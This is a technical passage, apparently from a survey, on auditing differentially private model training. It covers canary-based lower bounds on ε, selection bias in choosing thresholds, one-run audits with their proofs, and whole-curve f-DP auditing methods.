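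To get this efficiency, the auditor has to modify the training program, and in most of these experiments the canary entered every batch instead of a random selection. A program that chose its batches incorrectly would probably pass such an audit. Annamalai and colleagues therefore distinguish end-to-end audits of a program from audits of modified parts of it. They conclude that researchers are still far from audits of DP-SGD that are both efficient and tight, even with strong attackers.

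### When only the final model is visible

The same statistics tightened the bounds from black-box audits much less. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues used 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it, and obtained a bound of at most about 1.6, compared with a proven ε of 8.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, raised the bound by choosing the model's initial parameters. They first trained a model without privacy on half of the dataset, then trained it privately on the other half. The model already fit ordinary examples well when private training began, so their gradients were small and the canary's gradient was easier to detect. The privacy proof for DP-SGD still holds with this initialization, and developers often start private training from a model trained on public data.

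With a proven ε of 10, this method measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, while fixed random starting points gave only 3.41 and 0.69. Smaller datasets need less noise in total, and with 1,000 records the measured values rose to 7.21 and 6.95. When private training changed only the last layer of an existing network, the audit reached 8.30. The full-training audits used 100 models with the canary and 100 without it. Direct counting could not certify more than about 3.3 from that many models, so the results depend heavily on the Gaussian curve. These audits also used the entire dataset as a single batch, so they do not show how much random batches would hide the canary.

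Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, adopt the same kind of starting point but measure a different quantity. Many privacy accountants use Rényi DP, which limits an average of the likelihood ratio between the two datasets, raised to a power. For output distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1).

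The method estimates this divergence by training a small neural network on the losses of models with and without the canary, instead of counting right and wrong guesses. Kim and colleagues derive confidence limits and prove that no other method could use fewer samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also report higher bounds than earlier black-box audits on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested only orders up to 2 because their estimates become unreliable at high orders, which give more weight to the rare, revealing outcomes that matter most for ε. The optimality result applies to the statistical estimation, not the choice of canary, so a weak canary would still produce a low bound.

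These results leave open whether hiding the intermediate models protects anyone. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied this question in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker chooses the canary's gradients directly instead of supplying a canary example. The attacker fixes the whole sequence of gradients before training and sees only the final model.

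If the attacker puts the full clipping threshold c into one coordinate at every step, the canary moves that coordinate by T · c over T steps, ignoring the learning rate. The noise in the coordinate has standard deviation σc per step and √T · σc in total. Their ratio is √T/σ, the same μ as in the standard proof, which assumes the attacker sees every intermediate model. In this case the final model already contains all the evidence, so hiding the earlier models does not improve privacy. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on housing data with 5,000 runs per audit, and the original procedure gave an average bound of 7.1 against a proven ε of 8.

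When the canary entered only some of the steps, as it does with random batches, the bound matched the proof only if the attacker also designed the loss function and the batches were large relative to the noise. With small batches, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found strong evidence that concealment gives protection, although less than theorists have proved for simpler, convex models. The danger may also be smaller than their attack suggests, because nobody has shown that a real example could produce the gradients it uses.

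Training methods can also make audits fail. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DP-SGD that scores each example using the current model and leaves out the most unusual ones. The score depends on other examples only through the model, which is already private, so two neighboring datasets remain neighbors after filtering and the proven ε does not change. The measured ε fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy.

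Mislabeled and strange images make good canaries because they are unusual, but the filter tends to remove them for the same reason. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered training leaks less than the theory allows or current audits miss some of the leakage. They also built canaries to get past the filter, and the measured ε still improved. That is encouraging, but removing the kind of example an audit uses can lower its result. A near-zero bound for a filtered model is therefore weak evidence about the privacy of an ordinary-looking patient record that the filter keeps.

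### Choosing the threshold after the fact

In many of these audits, the auditors tried many thresholds on the same scores and reported whichever gave the highest bound, a statistical error that Dorseuil and colleagues call selection bias. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this by choosing the threshold on separate models.

With Gaussian noise and unlimited data, every threshold would give the same μ, and several studies used this fact to justify searching for the best threshold. In a finite sample, the values differ by chance. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of a Gaussian algorithm with a known μ. When they searched for the best threshold, up to 19.4 percent of the bounds exceeded the true value, although a 95 percent confidence level permits only 5 percent. More data made the problem worse. With μ = 2, the error rate rose from 1.8 percent with 100 samples per dataset to 19.4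 percent with 10,000.

An auditor can avoid the bias by using separate models or by setting wider limits that hold for all thresholds at once. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a mixture of the two. It splits the scores into five parts, uses each in turn to choose a threshold for the others, and corrects for taking the best of the five bounds. They repeated several earlier audits with the original procedure and with valid alternatives. The last column shows the better of two valid methods.

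| Audit | Proven ε | Original procedure | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step visible (*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Final model, chosen gradients (Cebere and colleagues, 2024) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Final model, last layer trained (Annamalai and De Cristofaro) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
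| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The correction matters most when ε is small. It removes almost all of the white-box bound at ε = 1, but most of the larger bounds remain fairly close to the proven values. The valid methods overstated μ in fewer than 0.5 percent of the simulated audits, so part of each drop comes from excess caution. The 19.4 percent figure comes from simulated scores and an optimal attack. A weaker attack on a real model gives a bound further below the true ε, so an inflated bound may still be correct. Inflation is most dangerous in the tightest audits, where a small overstatement can make correct software look faulty.

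### Many guesses from one model

All black-box audits described so far train a new model for every guess. Malek and colleagues proposed a way to make many guesses from one model for a narrower form of DP that protects only the labels, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues later adapted it to the full definition. The auditor prepares many pairs of examples and picks one from each pair at random for the training set. After training, the attacker guesses which example from each pair was used, so a thousand pairs yield a thousand guesses.

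The standard formulas treat these guesses as independent. If the noise in one run makes the model's losses unusually low, the same threshold can produce hundreds of false positives at once. A thousand guesses from that model may provide no more evidence than a few guesses from separate models, so the confidence limits would be much too narrow.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained 6,666 models to test the shortcut of taking several guesses from each model. In each setting they collected 1,000 guesses, taking 1, 10, 100 or all 1,000 from each model. For CIFAR-10 models trained privately, the lower bounds on ordinary images differed by at most 0.001. For the images that leaked most, taking 10 or 100 guesses per model changed the bound by 0.05, but taking all 1,000 from a single model produced a large error. Without private training, the shortcut substantially underestimated the leakage.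 These experiments support moderate use of the shortcut with DP-SGD, but they cannot guarantee its confidence level for another model or attack.

*Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) presents a method that accounts for the dependence. It places several randomly drawn canaries in each model and relies on "lifted DP", an equivalent form of DP in which the datasets and the test are also random. Guesses about these canaries are exchangeable, meaning that swapping two canaries does not change the probability of any pattern of results. They may still be correlated, so the method measures the correlation across training runs and adjusts the confidence interval. It needs fewer runs than a standard audit, but it still needs more than one to measure the correlation.

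Andrew and colleagues developed a single-run audit for federated learning. For ordinary training, Steinke and colleagues supplied the missing proof in 2023. Their proof relies on the fact that independent coin flips decide which canaries enter the training data.

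## One training run with many randomized canaries

A One-Run audit includes or excludes each canary by an independent coin flip, trains a single model, and uses that model to guess which canaries were included. Steinke and colleagues proved that the number of correct guesses gives a valid lower bound on ε, even though all the guesses depend on the same model. Andrew and colleagues' single-run method for federated learning has no such guarantee, and its estimate may lie above or below the true ε.

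The proof holds for any training algorithm and any attack, but this generality makes the bounds loose. Steinke and colleagues certified between 44 and 70 percent of the proven ε for image classifiers when they had access to every training step, and less when they had access to only the final model.

### The procedure

The audit has six steps:

1. Choose m canaries, and add them to a set of ordinary examples that always stay in the training data.
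2. Flip a fair coin for each canary, independently of the others. Keep canary i if its coin S_i is +1 and leave it out if S_i is −1.
3. Train one model on the resulting dataset.
4. Compute a score for each canary that tends to be higher if the model trained on it.
5. Guess "member" for the k₊ canaries with the highest scores and "non-member" for the k₋ canaries with the lowest scores. Abstain on the rest.
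6. Count the correct guesses among the r = k₊ + k₋ guesses, and report the largest ε that this count rules out.

The score depends on what the auditor can see. A black-box auditor can use the negative of the final model's loss on the canary. A white-box auditor measures how far each update moved the model in the direction that training on the canary would have pushed it, and sums these distances over all steps. The bound is still valid if the score is poor, but it is looser.

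Abstaining helps because a few confident guesses can be better evidence than many doubtful ones. Suppose an attack gets 95 of its 100 most confident guesses right and does no better than chance on another 900 canaries. An auditor who guesses on all 1,000 will get about 545 right, which certifies only ε ≥ 0.07 with 95 percent confidence and δ = 0. Using only the 100 confident guesses certifies ε ≥ 2.2 at the same confidence and δ.

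An auditor could also make every training example a canary. That would produce the most guesses, but the model would lose about half of its training data, and scoring every example could take a lot of computation. Independent coin flips make the size of the dataset random. An auditor who needs a fixed size can prepare pairs of examples and flip a coin to choose which one from each pair to include. The audit then measures ε for replacing one example with another, which can be up to twice the ε for adding or removing one.

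### Why dependent guesses still count

Treating guesses from one model as independent could make the bound invalid, and allowing for the combined effect of all m canaries would mean dividing the bound by m. Steinke and colleagues avoid both problems by holding the model fixed and analyzing how much randomness remains in the coin flips that decided which canaries were included.

Take the case δ = 0. Let T be the list of guesses, and let t be the list the auditor actually obtained. The auditor computes T from the model without looking at the coins, so the DP guarantee covers T as well. Now consider one coin, S_i, and suppose someone already knows all the coins before it. Let a be the probability of obtaining t if S_i = +1, and b the probability if S_i = −1, both given those earlier coins. By Bayes' rule,

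Pr[S_i = +1 | t, earlier coins] = a · Pr[S_i = +1] / (a · Pr[S_i = +1] + b · Pr[S_i = −1]).

**The prior of one half enters in this line.** The auditor flipped a fair coin that had nothing to do with the earlier ones, so Pr[S_i = +1] and Pr[S_i = −1] both equal ½. They cancel, which leaves

Pr[S_i = +1 | t, earlier coins] = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + b/a).

Changing S_i adds or removes one example, so DP keeps the ratio b/a between e^(−ε) and e^ε. (The later coins are still unknown, but they have the same distribution whichever way S_i fell, so averaging over them does not break this limit.) The probability that S_i = +1 is therefore at most

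p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and the same limit applies to S_i = −1. Whatever the auditor guessed about this canary, the guess is right with probability at most p, even for someone who knows whether all the earlier guesses were right.

The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of guesses. Let W_k be the number of correct guesses among the first k, and let B_k be the number of heads in k independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The claim is that W_k is never more likely than B_k to reach any given value v. It is true for k = 0, when both counts are zero. Suppose it is true for k − 1. To have at least v correct guesses after k, the auditor must either have v already or have exactly v − 1 and get the next one right. The next guess is right with probability at most p, so

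Pr[W_k ≥ v] ≤ Pr[W_(k−1) ≥ v] + p · Pr[W_(k−1) = v − 1]
= (1 − p) · Pr[W_(k−1) ≥ v] + p · Pr[W_(k−1) ≥ v − 1].

By the induction hypothesis, replacing W_(k−1) with B_(k−1) cannot make the last line smaller, and the result equals Pr[B_k ≥ v]. This completes the induction, so the probability of at least v correct guesses out of r is no greater than under a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability p.

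This limit is the tightest possible for pure DP, because randomized response on each coin produces exactly this binomial distribution. The proof also shows why noise shared across canaries doesn't invalidate the limit. A training run with unusually low losses may mislead the auditor about many canaries at once, but it cannot make the guesses more accurate than the limit allows.

The coins do not have to be fair as long as the auditor knows their odds. If each canary enters the data with probability 0.9, a "member" guess is right 90 percent of the time even when the model leaks nothing, and the limit on its accuracy becomes 0.9e^ε/(0.9e^ε + 0.1). Steinke and colleagues expect fair coins to work best because uneven ones weaken the signal. An auditor who did not assign membership does not know the probability of inclusion, and so cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate this limit.

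The argument grew out of research on generalization, the study of whether patterns found in a sample also hold in the population it came from. DP algorithms generalize well because the sample still looks almost like a fresh random draw even after someone sees the output. Steinke and colleagues refined a proof of this kind so that it can be informative at any ε, whereas the earlier theorem, by Jung, Ligett and colleagues, gave no information once ε reached 0.69.

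### From 800 correct guesses to a lower bound

Suppose an auditor guesses on all 1,000 canaries and gets 800 right. An expected accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to ε = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But an algorithm with a smaller ε could also produce 800 correct guesses by luck, so the auditor calculates how likely that result would be for each value of ε.

| Assumed ε | Highest possible accuracy per guess | Expected correct guesses at that accuracy | Chance of 800 or more |
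|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.1% | 731 | Less than one in a million |
| 1.25 | 77.7% | 777 | 4.5% |
| 1.30 | 78.6% | 786 | 15% |
| 1.39 | 80.0% | 800 | 52% |

The largest ε with a chance below 5 percent is about 1.25, so the audit certifies ε ≥ 1.25 at 95 percent confidence. This is lower than 1.39 because the sample is finite, and the gap is larger for smaller samples. With 75 correct guesses out of 100, the accuracy corresponds to ε = 1.10, but the audit certifies only ε ≥ 0.70.

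More guesses bring the lower bound closer to the true ε. Steinke and colleagues consider an ideal attack on an algorithm with ε = 4, in which 98.2 percent of guesses are correct, the most that pure DP allows on average. With 10,000 guesses, the bound is 3.87. High values of ε still require many canaries. To certify a lower bound of ε = 8 with δ = 0, an auditor who never made a mistake would need about 9,000 canaries. These could all share one training run, whereas a multi-run audit that counts errors directly would need about 22,000 runs.

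### What δ adds

When δ is positive, DP permits rare outputs that give away a coin completely. The Bayes calculation fails for those outputs, and each canary has a probability of up to 2δ of being affected, counting both values of its coin. The expected number of failures among m canaries is therefore at most 2mδ. Let f(v) be the binomial probability of at least v correct guesses in the pure case. The limit becomes

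Pr[at least v correct] ≤ f(v) + 2mδ · max over i of [f(v − i) − f(v)] / i.

The second term allows for failures that happen together. An average of 0.02 failures per run could mean one failure in every 50 runs or 20 failures in one run out of 1,000. The auditor does not know which pattern applies, so the formula uses the number of simultaneous failures, i, that would most increase the chance of v correct guesses.

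For the 800 correct guesses with δ = 10⁻⁵, the extra term is too small to change the bound of 1.25. It matters more when the auditor abstains often, because all m canaries count toward possible failures while only r guesses provide evidence. If the same 1,000 guesses came from a pool of 100,000 canaries, the bound would fall to about 1.2. In Steinke and colleagues' example, with δ = 10⁻⁴, 75 correct guesses out of 100 certify ε ≥ 0.699 if there are 100 canaries and ε ≥ 0.673 if there are 1,000.

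The formula has to cover even algorithms that nobody would expect to encounter. Steinke and colleagues construct one whose failures all occur in one run out of 20. With 100,000 canaries, 1,500 guesses and δ = 10⁻⁵, the output reveals the coin flip behind an average of only one guess per run, but this algorithm reveals about 20 in one run and none in the other 19. An audit with 95 percent confidence may be wrong only one time in 20, so it has to account for that run.

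Ordinary training is unlikely to behave this way, but Steinke and colleagues know of no general method for ruling it out. Choosing a much smaller δ does not solve the problem. It raises the auditor's lower bound somewhat, but it also raises the proven ε, which is the upper bound the auditor compares it with.

### White-box results on CIFAR-10

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. Their strongest audit used 5,000 canaries alongside the full training set of 50,000 images. The canaries were single-coordinate gradients, as in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. Each used a different coordinate, so the auditor could look for each canary in a different parameter of the model.

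With a proven ε of 8, the audited model classified 76 percent of test images correctly, compared with 78 percent for a model without canaries. A developer could therefore audit the training run that produces the final model, with a small loss of accuracy, instead of doing separate training runs.

In experiments, increasing the number of canaries from 10 to 5,000 raised the bounds, with diminishing returns. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, later found little change beyond 1,000 canaries. Adding 10,000 ordinary images did not weaken the audit, probably because their gradients barely affect the canaries' coordinates. The number of training steps made no clear difference, as long as the noise was adjusted to keep the same overall guarantee.

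The published bounds are too high for their stated confidence level because Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. They acknowledged this selection bias, which also affects many multi-run audits, but called it a "minor issue". Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times at each ε, with the original procedure and with valid alternatives.

| Proven ε | Published bound | Repeated, original procedure | Repeated, best valid method |
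|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.57 | 3.09 |

The correction lowers the bounds by 13 to 34 percent, so the issue matters when ε is small. As with multi-run audits, part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative. Steinke and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which the number of guesses may depend on the scores. That version does not cover choosing the number that gives the highest bound, because finding that number requires checking the guesses against the coins. The auditor can validly fix the number in advance, or choose it using half of the canaries and compute the bound on the other half.

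Even without the correction, the bounds are too loose to catch some serious mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors, modeled on ones found in real software, in DP-SGD code that claimed ε = 8, then ran Steinke and colleagues' audit with 5,000 canaries.

| Planted error | True ε | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 |
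| Twice as many training steps as the accountant assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Examples sampled at twice the assumed rate | 18.9 | 5.5 |

The bound rose in every faulty case but never passed 8, so the audit missed all three errors. A developer who knew that correct code usually gives about 3.3 might become suspicious at 5.5, but that result does not prove a violation. When the true ε was 22, the number of canaries was part of the problem, because even 5,000 correct guesses could not certify more than about 7.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit's result of 5.5 was well below that limit.

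### When the auditor sees only the final model

In the black-box experiments, the auditor could only insert images and examine the final model. The canaries were images from the CIFAR-10 test set, some with correct labels and some with wrong ones. The auditor scored each canary by the model's loss on it and reported the higher of the bounds from the two kinds of canary.

These audits produced weaker bounds, and more canaries did not always help. Steinke and colleagues first made every training example a canary and compared sets of 500, 1,000 and 10,000. A small set gives too few guesses for a confident bound. They suggest that with a large set, the model lacks the capacity to memorize every canary, so each one is harder to detect. White-box gradient canaries avoid this problem because each has its own coordinate.

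Adding ordinary training images also reduced the bounds considerably. This is a problem for real audits, because a useful model needs far more ordinary examples than canaries. As with multi-run audits of final models, the low bounds could mean either that the privacy proof is loose or that the attack is weak.

One weakness of the attack was that it ignored how difficult each image is to classify. Some images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, so a low loss on such an image is weak evidence of membership. An auditor with many models can estimate each image's difficulty and adjust its score, but Steinke and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this with one model.

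*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves canaries by calculating how small changes to them would affect the outcome of training. In some cases, this raised the lower bounds for private image classifiers to several times those obtained with earlier canaries. The auditor can optimize the canaries with little compute on a small model trained without differential privacy, and they still work on larger models trained with DP-SGD.

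Optimized canaries have not made One-Run audits dependable at low ε. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compared two kinds of optimized canary with random and mislabeled ones on private CIFAR-10 models. The optimized canaries gave clearly higher bounds at a proven ε of 10, but at ε = 1 all four kinds gave bounds close to zero. Results also varied widely from run to run, so a developer who audits only one run could get an unusually low bound by chance.

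### Why Gaussian noise leaves a gap

Some of the looseness remains even with the best possible attack. Steinke and colleagues show this with an idealized example in which the auditor uses such an attack and knows the exact distribution of the scores. For each of 100,000 canaries, the algorithm publishes the canary's coin, +1 or −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. The two possible means are one standard deviation apart, so the algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1, and its true ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 4.38.

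The auditor guesses +1 for the highest published values and −1 for the lowest, and abstains on those in between. The best result comes from 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are correct. It certifies ε ≥ 2.675, or 61 percent of the true value.

Most of the gap comes from the accuracy of the guesses. Guessing 1,439 of 1,510 correctly corresponds to ε = 3.0, far below 4.38. Allowing for sampling error reduces this to about 2.8, and allowing for δ reduces it further to 2.675.

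Guessing only from the most extreme values would make the guesses more accurate but also fewer. To be as reliable as pure DP with ε = 4.38 permits, a guess would need a published value above 8.76 or below −8.76. Only about five of the 100,000 canaries would produce such a value.

An auditor who guessed only on the 100 most extreme values would get about 98 right. That would certify ε ≥ 2.7 if δ = 0, but only about ε ≥ 0.7 if δ = 10⁻⁵, because an algorithm that occasionally revealed many coins at once could do equally well with a much smaller ε. Randomized response avoids this conflict because every guess is equally reliable, so the auditor never needs to abstain.

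The gap is even larger when measured in δ. For this algorithm to have a true ε of 2.675, δ would have to be about 0.0039, which is 393 times the value in the example. Steinke and colleagues conclude that their theorem cannot be improved much if it must hold for all (ε, δ)-DP algorithms. These include algorithms whose failures are rare but affect many coins at once, whereas the Gaussian algorithm treats each coin separately. A tighter One-Run audit therefore has to test a more specific claim than a single (ε, δ) pair, such as a claim about the algorithm's whole trade-off curve.

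## Auditing the whole privacy curve in one run

The privacy accountant for DP-SGD computes a whole trade-off curve, but Steinke and colleagues' audit tests only one (ε, δ) pair from it. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) keeps the same experiment but tests the entire curve. In simulations with Gaussian noise, its bounds reach 80 to 89 percent of the true ε, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the earlier theorem. Later methods get even closer to the true ε, mostly by assuming more about how the model leaks.

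### Why one pair describes Gaussian noise badly

A single (ε, δ) pair can give a much looser limit on attack success than the full privacy curve does, as Gomez and colleagues' example showed. For the Gaussian algorithm with μ = 1, the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) gives the correct limit only at an FPR of about 5 in 10 million and at the point where the false negative rate is equally low. Choosing another δ moves these two points, but the limit is still too loose everywhere else.

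A One-Run audit needs limits on common events as well as rare ones, because its proof has to cover every possible number of correct guesses. Mahloujifar and colleagues took pairs from the curve at 60 values of δ between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹ and tested each against the same guesses. Each test rejects when the number of correct guesses passes some cutoff, so rejecting when any test does is the same as using the lowest cutoff, and the risk of a false alarm stays at 5 percent. For μ = 1, using many pairs raised the bound only from 2.61 to 2.71, because each test still relied on a single pair for all events.

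### From one canary to the number of correct guesses

Their own method has three steps. Let F(x) = 1 − f(x) be the highest TPR that the claimed curve f allows at an FPR of x. For Gaussian DP, F(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(x) + μ).

The method starts with a single canary. Let E be some event that depends on the model and the other canaries' coins. Let a be the probability that E happens and the guess about this canary is right, and b the probability that E happens and the guess is wrong. Then

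a ≤ F(b).

If the model and the guess stay the same, flipping the canary's coin turns a wrong guess into a right one. f-DP limits how much the flip can change the probability of any set of models. When E is certain, b = 1 − a, and for Gaussian DP the inequality becomes a ≤ Φ(μ/2). With μ = 1, the auditor guesses a coin correctly at most 69 percent of the time.

This limit alone still permits an algorithm for which the auditor gets every guess right in 69 percent of runs and every guess wrong in the rest. The next step rules that out by limiting p_j, the probability of exactly j correct guesses. Let E be the event that exactly j − 1 of the guesses about the other canaries are right. When E occurs, the total is j if the guess about this canary is right and j − 1 if it is wrong.

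The same limit holds for every canary, so Mahloujifar and colleagues shuffle the canaries and average over all the orders. Suppose there are m canaries and the auditor makes r guesses. In a run with j correct guesses, a canary picked at random has a correct guess with probability j/m. In a run with j − 1 correct guesses, it has a wrong guess with probability (r − j + 1)/m. Therefore

(j/m) · p_j ≤ F( ((r − j + 1)/m) · p_(j−1) ).

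With thousands of canaries, any exact number of correct guesses is improbable, and F allows very large increases for improbable events. At μ = 1, an event with a probability of 5 in 10 million can become about 100 times as likely, whereas one with a probability of 30 percent can become only 2.3 times as likely. The full theorem therefore adds up the probabilities of several counts before applying F. For any set T of counts between 1 and r,

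Σ_(j∈T) (j/m) · p_j ≤ F( 1/(k − 1) · Σ_(j∈T) ((r − j + 1)/m) · p_(j−1) ),

where k is the number of options for each canary. When a coin decides whether the canary is in or out, k = 2 and the factor 1/(k − 1) disappears.

In the last step, the auditor, having got v guesses right, uses a short program to test the claimed curve. The program starts by assuming that the curve is correct and that the probability of v or more correct guesses is 5 percent. Rearranged, the inequality then gives a minimum probability for runs with slightly fewer correct guesses, and the program repeats this calculation down to zero correct guesses. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, the two assumptions can't both be true. The probability of v or more correct guesses under the claimed curve must then be below 5 percent, so the auditor rejects the curve.

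### A case with two canaries

Suppose an auditor guesses both coins of two canaries, and the claimed curve is Gaussian with μ = 1. How likely can two correct guesses be? Taking T = {2} and then T = {1, 2} gives

p₂ ≤ F(p₁/2) and p₂ + p₁/2 ≤ F(p₀ + p₁/2).

The inverse of F subtracts μ instead of adding it. If p₂ were 0.55, the first inequality would therefore require p₁/2 to be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) − 1) = Φ(−0.874) = 0.191. The left side of the second inequality, p₂ + p₁/2, would then be at least 0.55 + 0.191 = 0.741, which would require p₀ + p₁/2 to be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.741) − 1) = 0.362. But p₂ + p₁/2 and p₀ + p₁/2 must sum to 1, and their lower bounds sum to 0.741 + 0.362 = 1.103, so p₂ cannot be 0.55.

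Repeating the calculation with other values shows that p₂ can be at most 0.52. An algorithm that adds separate Gaussian noise to each coin reaches 0.69² = 0.48. The limit is slightly higher because it covers every algorithm with this curve, including those for which the two guesses tend to be right together.

In larger audits, the program also weakens the bound by initially treating every run with at least v correct guesses as if it had exactly v, although any realistic attack that gets exactly v right in some runs would get more right in others. Mahloujifar and colleagues believe this accounts for the gap that remains in their results, and leave it for others to close.

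### Guessing among k alternatives

The theorem also covers a different experiment, in which the auditor prepares m sets of k examples each, picks one example from every set at random, and trains on the m chosen examples. The attacker then guesses which example was chosen from each set. This resembles reconstructing training data, except that the attacker picks from a list of k candidates.

A correct guess is stronger evidence of leakage when the auditor has more alternatives to choose from. Under pure DP, the limit on accuracy falls from e^ε/(e^ε + 1) with two options to e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) with k. A hundred correct guesses about coin flips certify ε ≥ 3.49, while a hundred correct picks from sets of 50 certify a lower bound of about 7.4. This helps an auditor who can insert only a few canaries.

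But the auditor must prepare 5,000 examples for those 100 sets, and the resulting ε applies to replacing one example with another. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets of up to 5,000 examples each, but only in simulations of Gaussian noise. With a trained network, the auditor may not be able to tell which of 50 similar images was used in training, and low accuracy would cancel the advantage.

### Results for Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10

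The simulations use Steinke and colleagues' idealized Gaussian example at four noise levels, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 canaries (a million in the last row).

| μ | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | The same, at 60 values of δ | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

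These figures are typical results rather than outcomes of individual audits. Mahloujifar and colleagues averaged the number of correct guesses over 100 simulations and reported the number of guesses that gave the highest bound. They did this for both methods, so the comparison is fair, but choosing the number of guesses this way in a real audit would cause selection bias.

Adding more canaries eventually lowers the older bound, because its allowance for failures grows with m · δ. The whole-curve bound, however, kept improving up to 10 million canaries.

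For CIFAR-10, they repeated Steinke and colleagues' strongest white-box audit. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 80 to 77 percent at a proven ε of 8. The whole-curve bounds were higher at each ε they tested. When Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison at ε = 8, they obtained bounds of 4.70 with the whole curve and 3.33 with the older theorem, an improvement of about 40 percent. The whole-curve method requires no change to the training or the attack, so an auditor could apply it to guesses from an earlier audit.

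### Which curves the auditor tests

A test of one curve is valid whatever the algorithm's true curve is, but reporting a number for ε requires another assumption. Mahloujifar and colleagues arrange a family of curves from weak to strong privacy, such as Gaussian curves with increasing noise, and find the strongest one that the guesses do not refute. They then convert that curve to an ε at the chosen δ. This conversion is justified only if the algorithm's true curve belongs to the family or at least resembles its members.

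The choice of family can greatly change the resulting ε. Suppose an attack guesses 80 percent of coins correctly, with no sampling error. If the algorithm uses randomized response, this accuracy corresponds to ε = 1.39. If its curve is Gaussian, the same accuracy corresponds to μ = 1.68, which gives an ε of about 8.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian ε is higher because that curve also allows rare outputs that are far more revealing. An auditor who only counts correct guesses cannot tell whether these outputs occur.

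For DP-SGD with every step visible, the auditor has good reason to use the family of curves obtained by fixing the sampling rate and number of steps and varying the noise, because the accountant's curve depends on these three parameters. If the program samples at the wrong rate, the reported ε may be inaccurate, but a rejection of the claimed curve is still valid.

The choice is harder to defend when the auditor sees only the final model. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that many researchers expect such a model to behave like a Gaussian algorithm with extra noise, but concede that this may be impossible to prove. They also report Gaussian-based values of ε for models trained on images and shopping records without privacy protection. Like the earlier Gaussian bounds for training without noise, these values show that the attack worked but are weak evidence of the true ε.

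### Assuming that canaries leak separately

The two-canary example showed that the recursion allows for guesses that tend to be right together. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove this allowance by comparing the audit with an ideal one in which each coin passes through a separate channel that has exactly the privacy the claimed curve permits.

They also calculate how accurate an attacker's most confident guesses should be. If an attacker keeps one guess out of billions, that guess should be nearly perfect under a Gaussian curve, even when privacy is strong. The relevant score is the absolute value of the log-likelihood ratio, L, between "member" and "non-member". A guess with score L is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^L). The auditor keeps the r guesses with the highest scores out of m. Let W be the rank of the best discarded guess, on a scale from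 0 to 1, and let γ(W) be the average error rate of guesses that rank above W. The probability of at most u errors is then

E_W [ Pr[ Binomial(r, γ(W)) ≤ u ] ],

where W follows a Beta(m − r, r + 1) distribution. The auditor rejects the curve if this probability is 5 percent or less.

For the guesses in Steinke and colleagues' Gaussian example, where the true ε is 4.38, this formula certifies ε ≥ 4.1 instead of 2.675. Xiang and colleagues also found that their bound approached the true ε of Gaussian algorithms as the number of canaries grew, even when the algorithm used each coin only some of the time, as DP-SGD does with its random batches. With 90 percent sampling, a million canaries and a true ε of 1.88, their bound was 1.83, compared with 0.52 for the older theorem. In their Gaussian tests, making more guesses always raised the bound, so the auditor did not have to search for the best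 number of guesses.

The method assumes that knowing which other guesses are right never makes a coin easier to guess than the curve allows for a single canary. f-DP does not imply this, and Xiang and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that publishes all the coins with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. If many guesses are right, the coins were almost certainly published, so the next guess will be right too. Steinke and colleagues' theorem covers such algorithms, but Xiang and colleagues regard them as contrived and consider the assumption reasonable for real audits.

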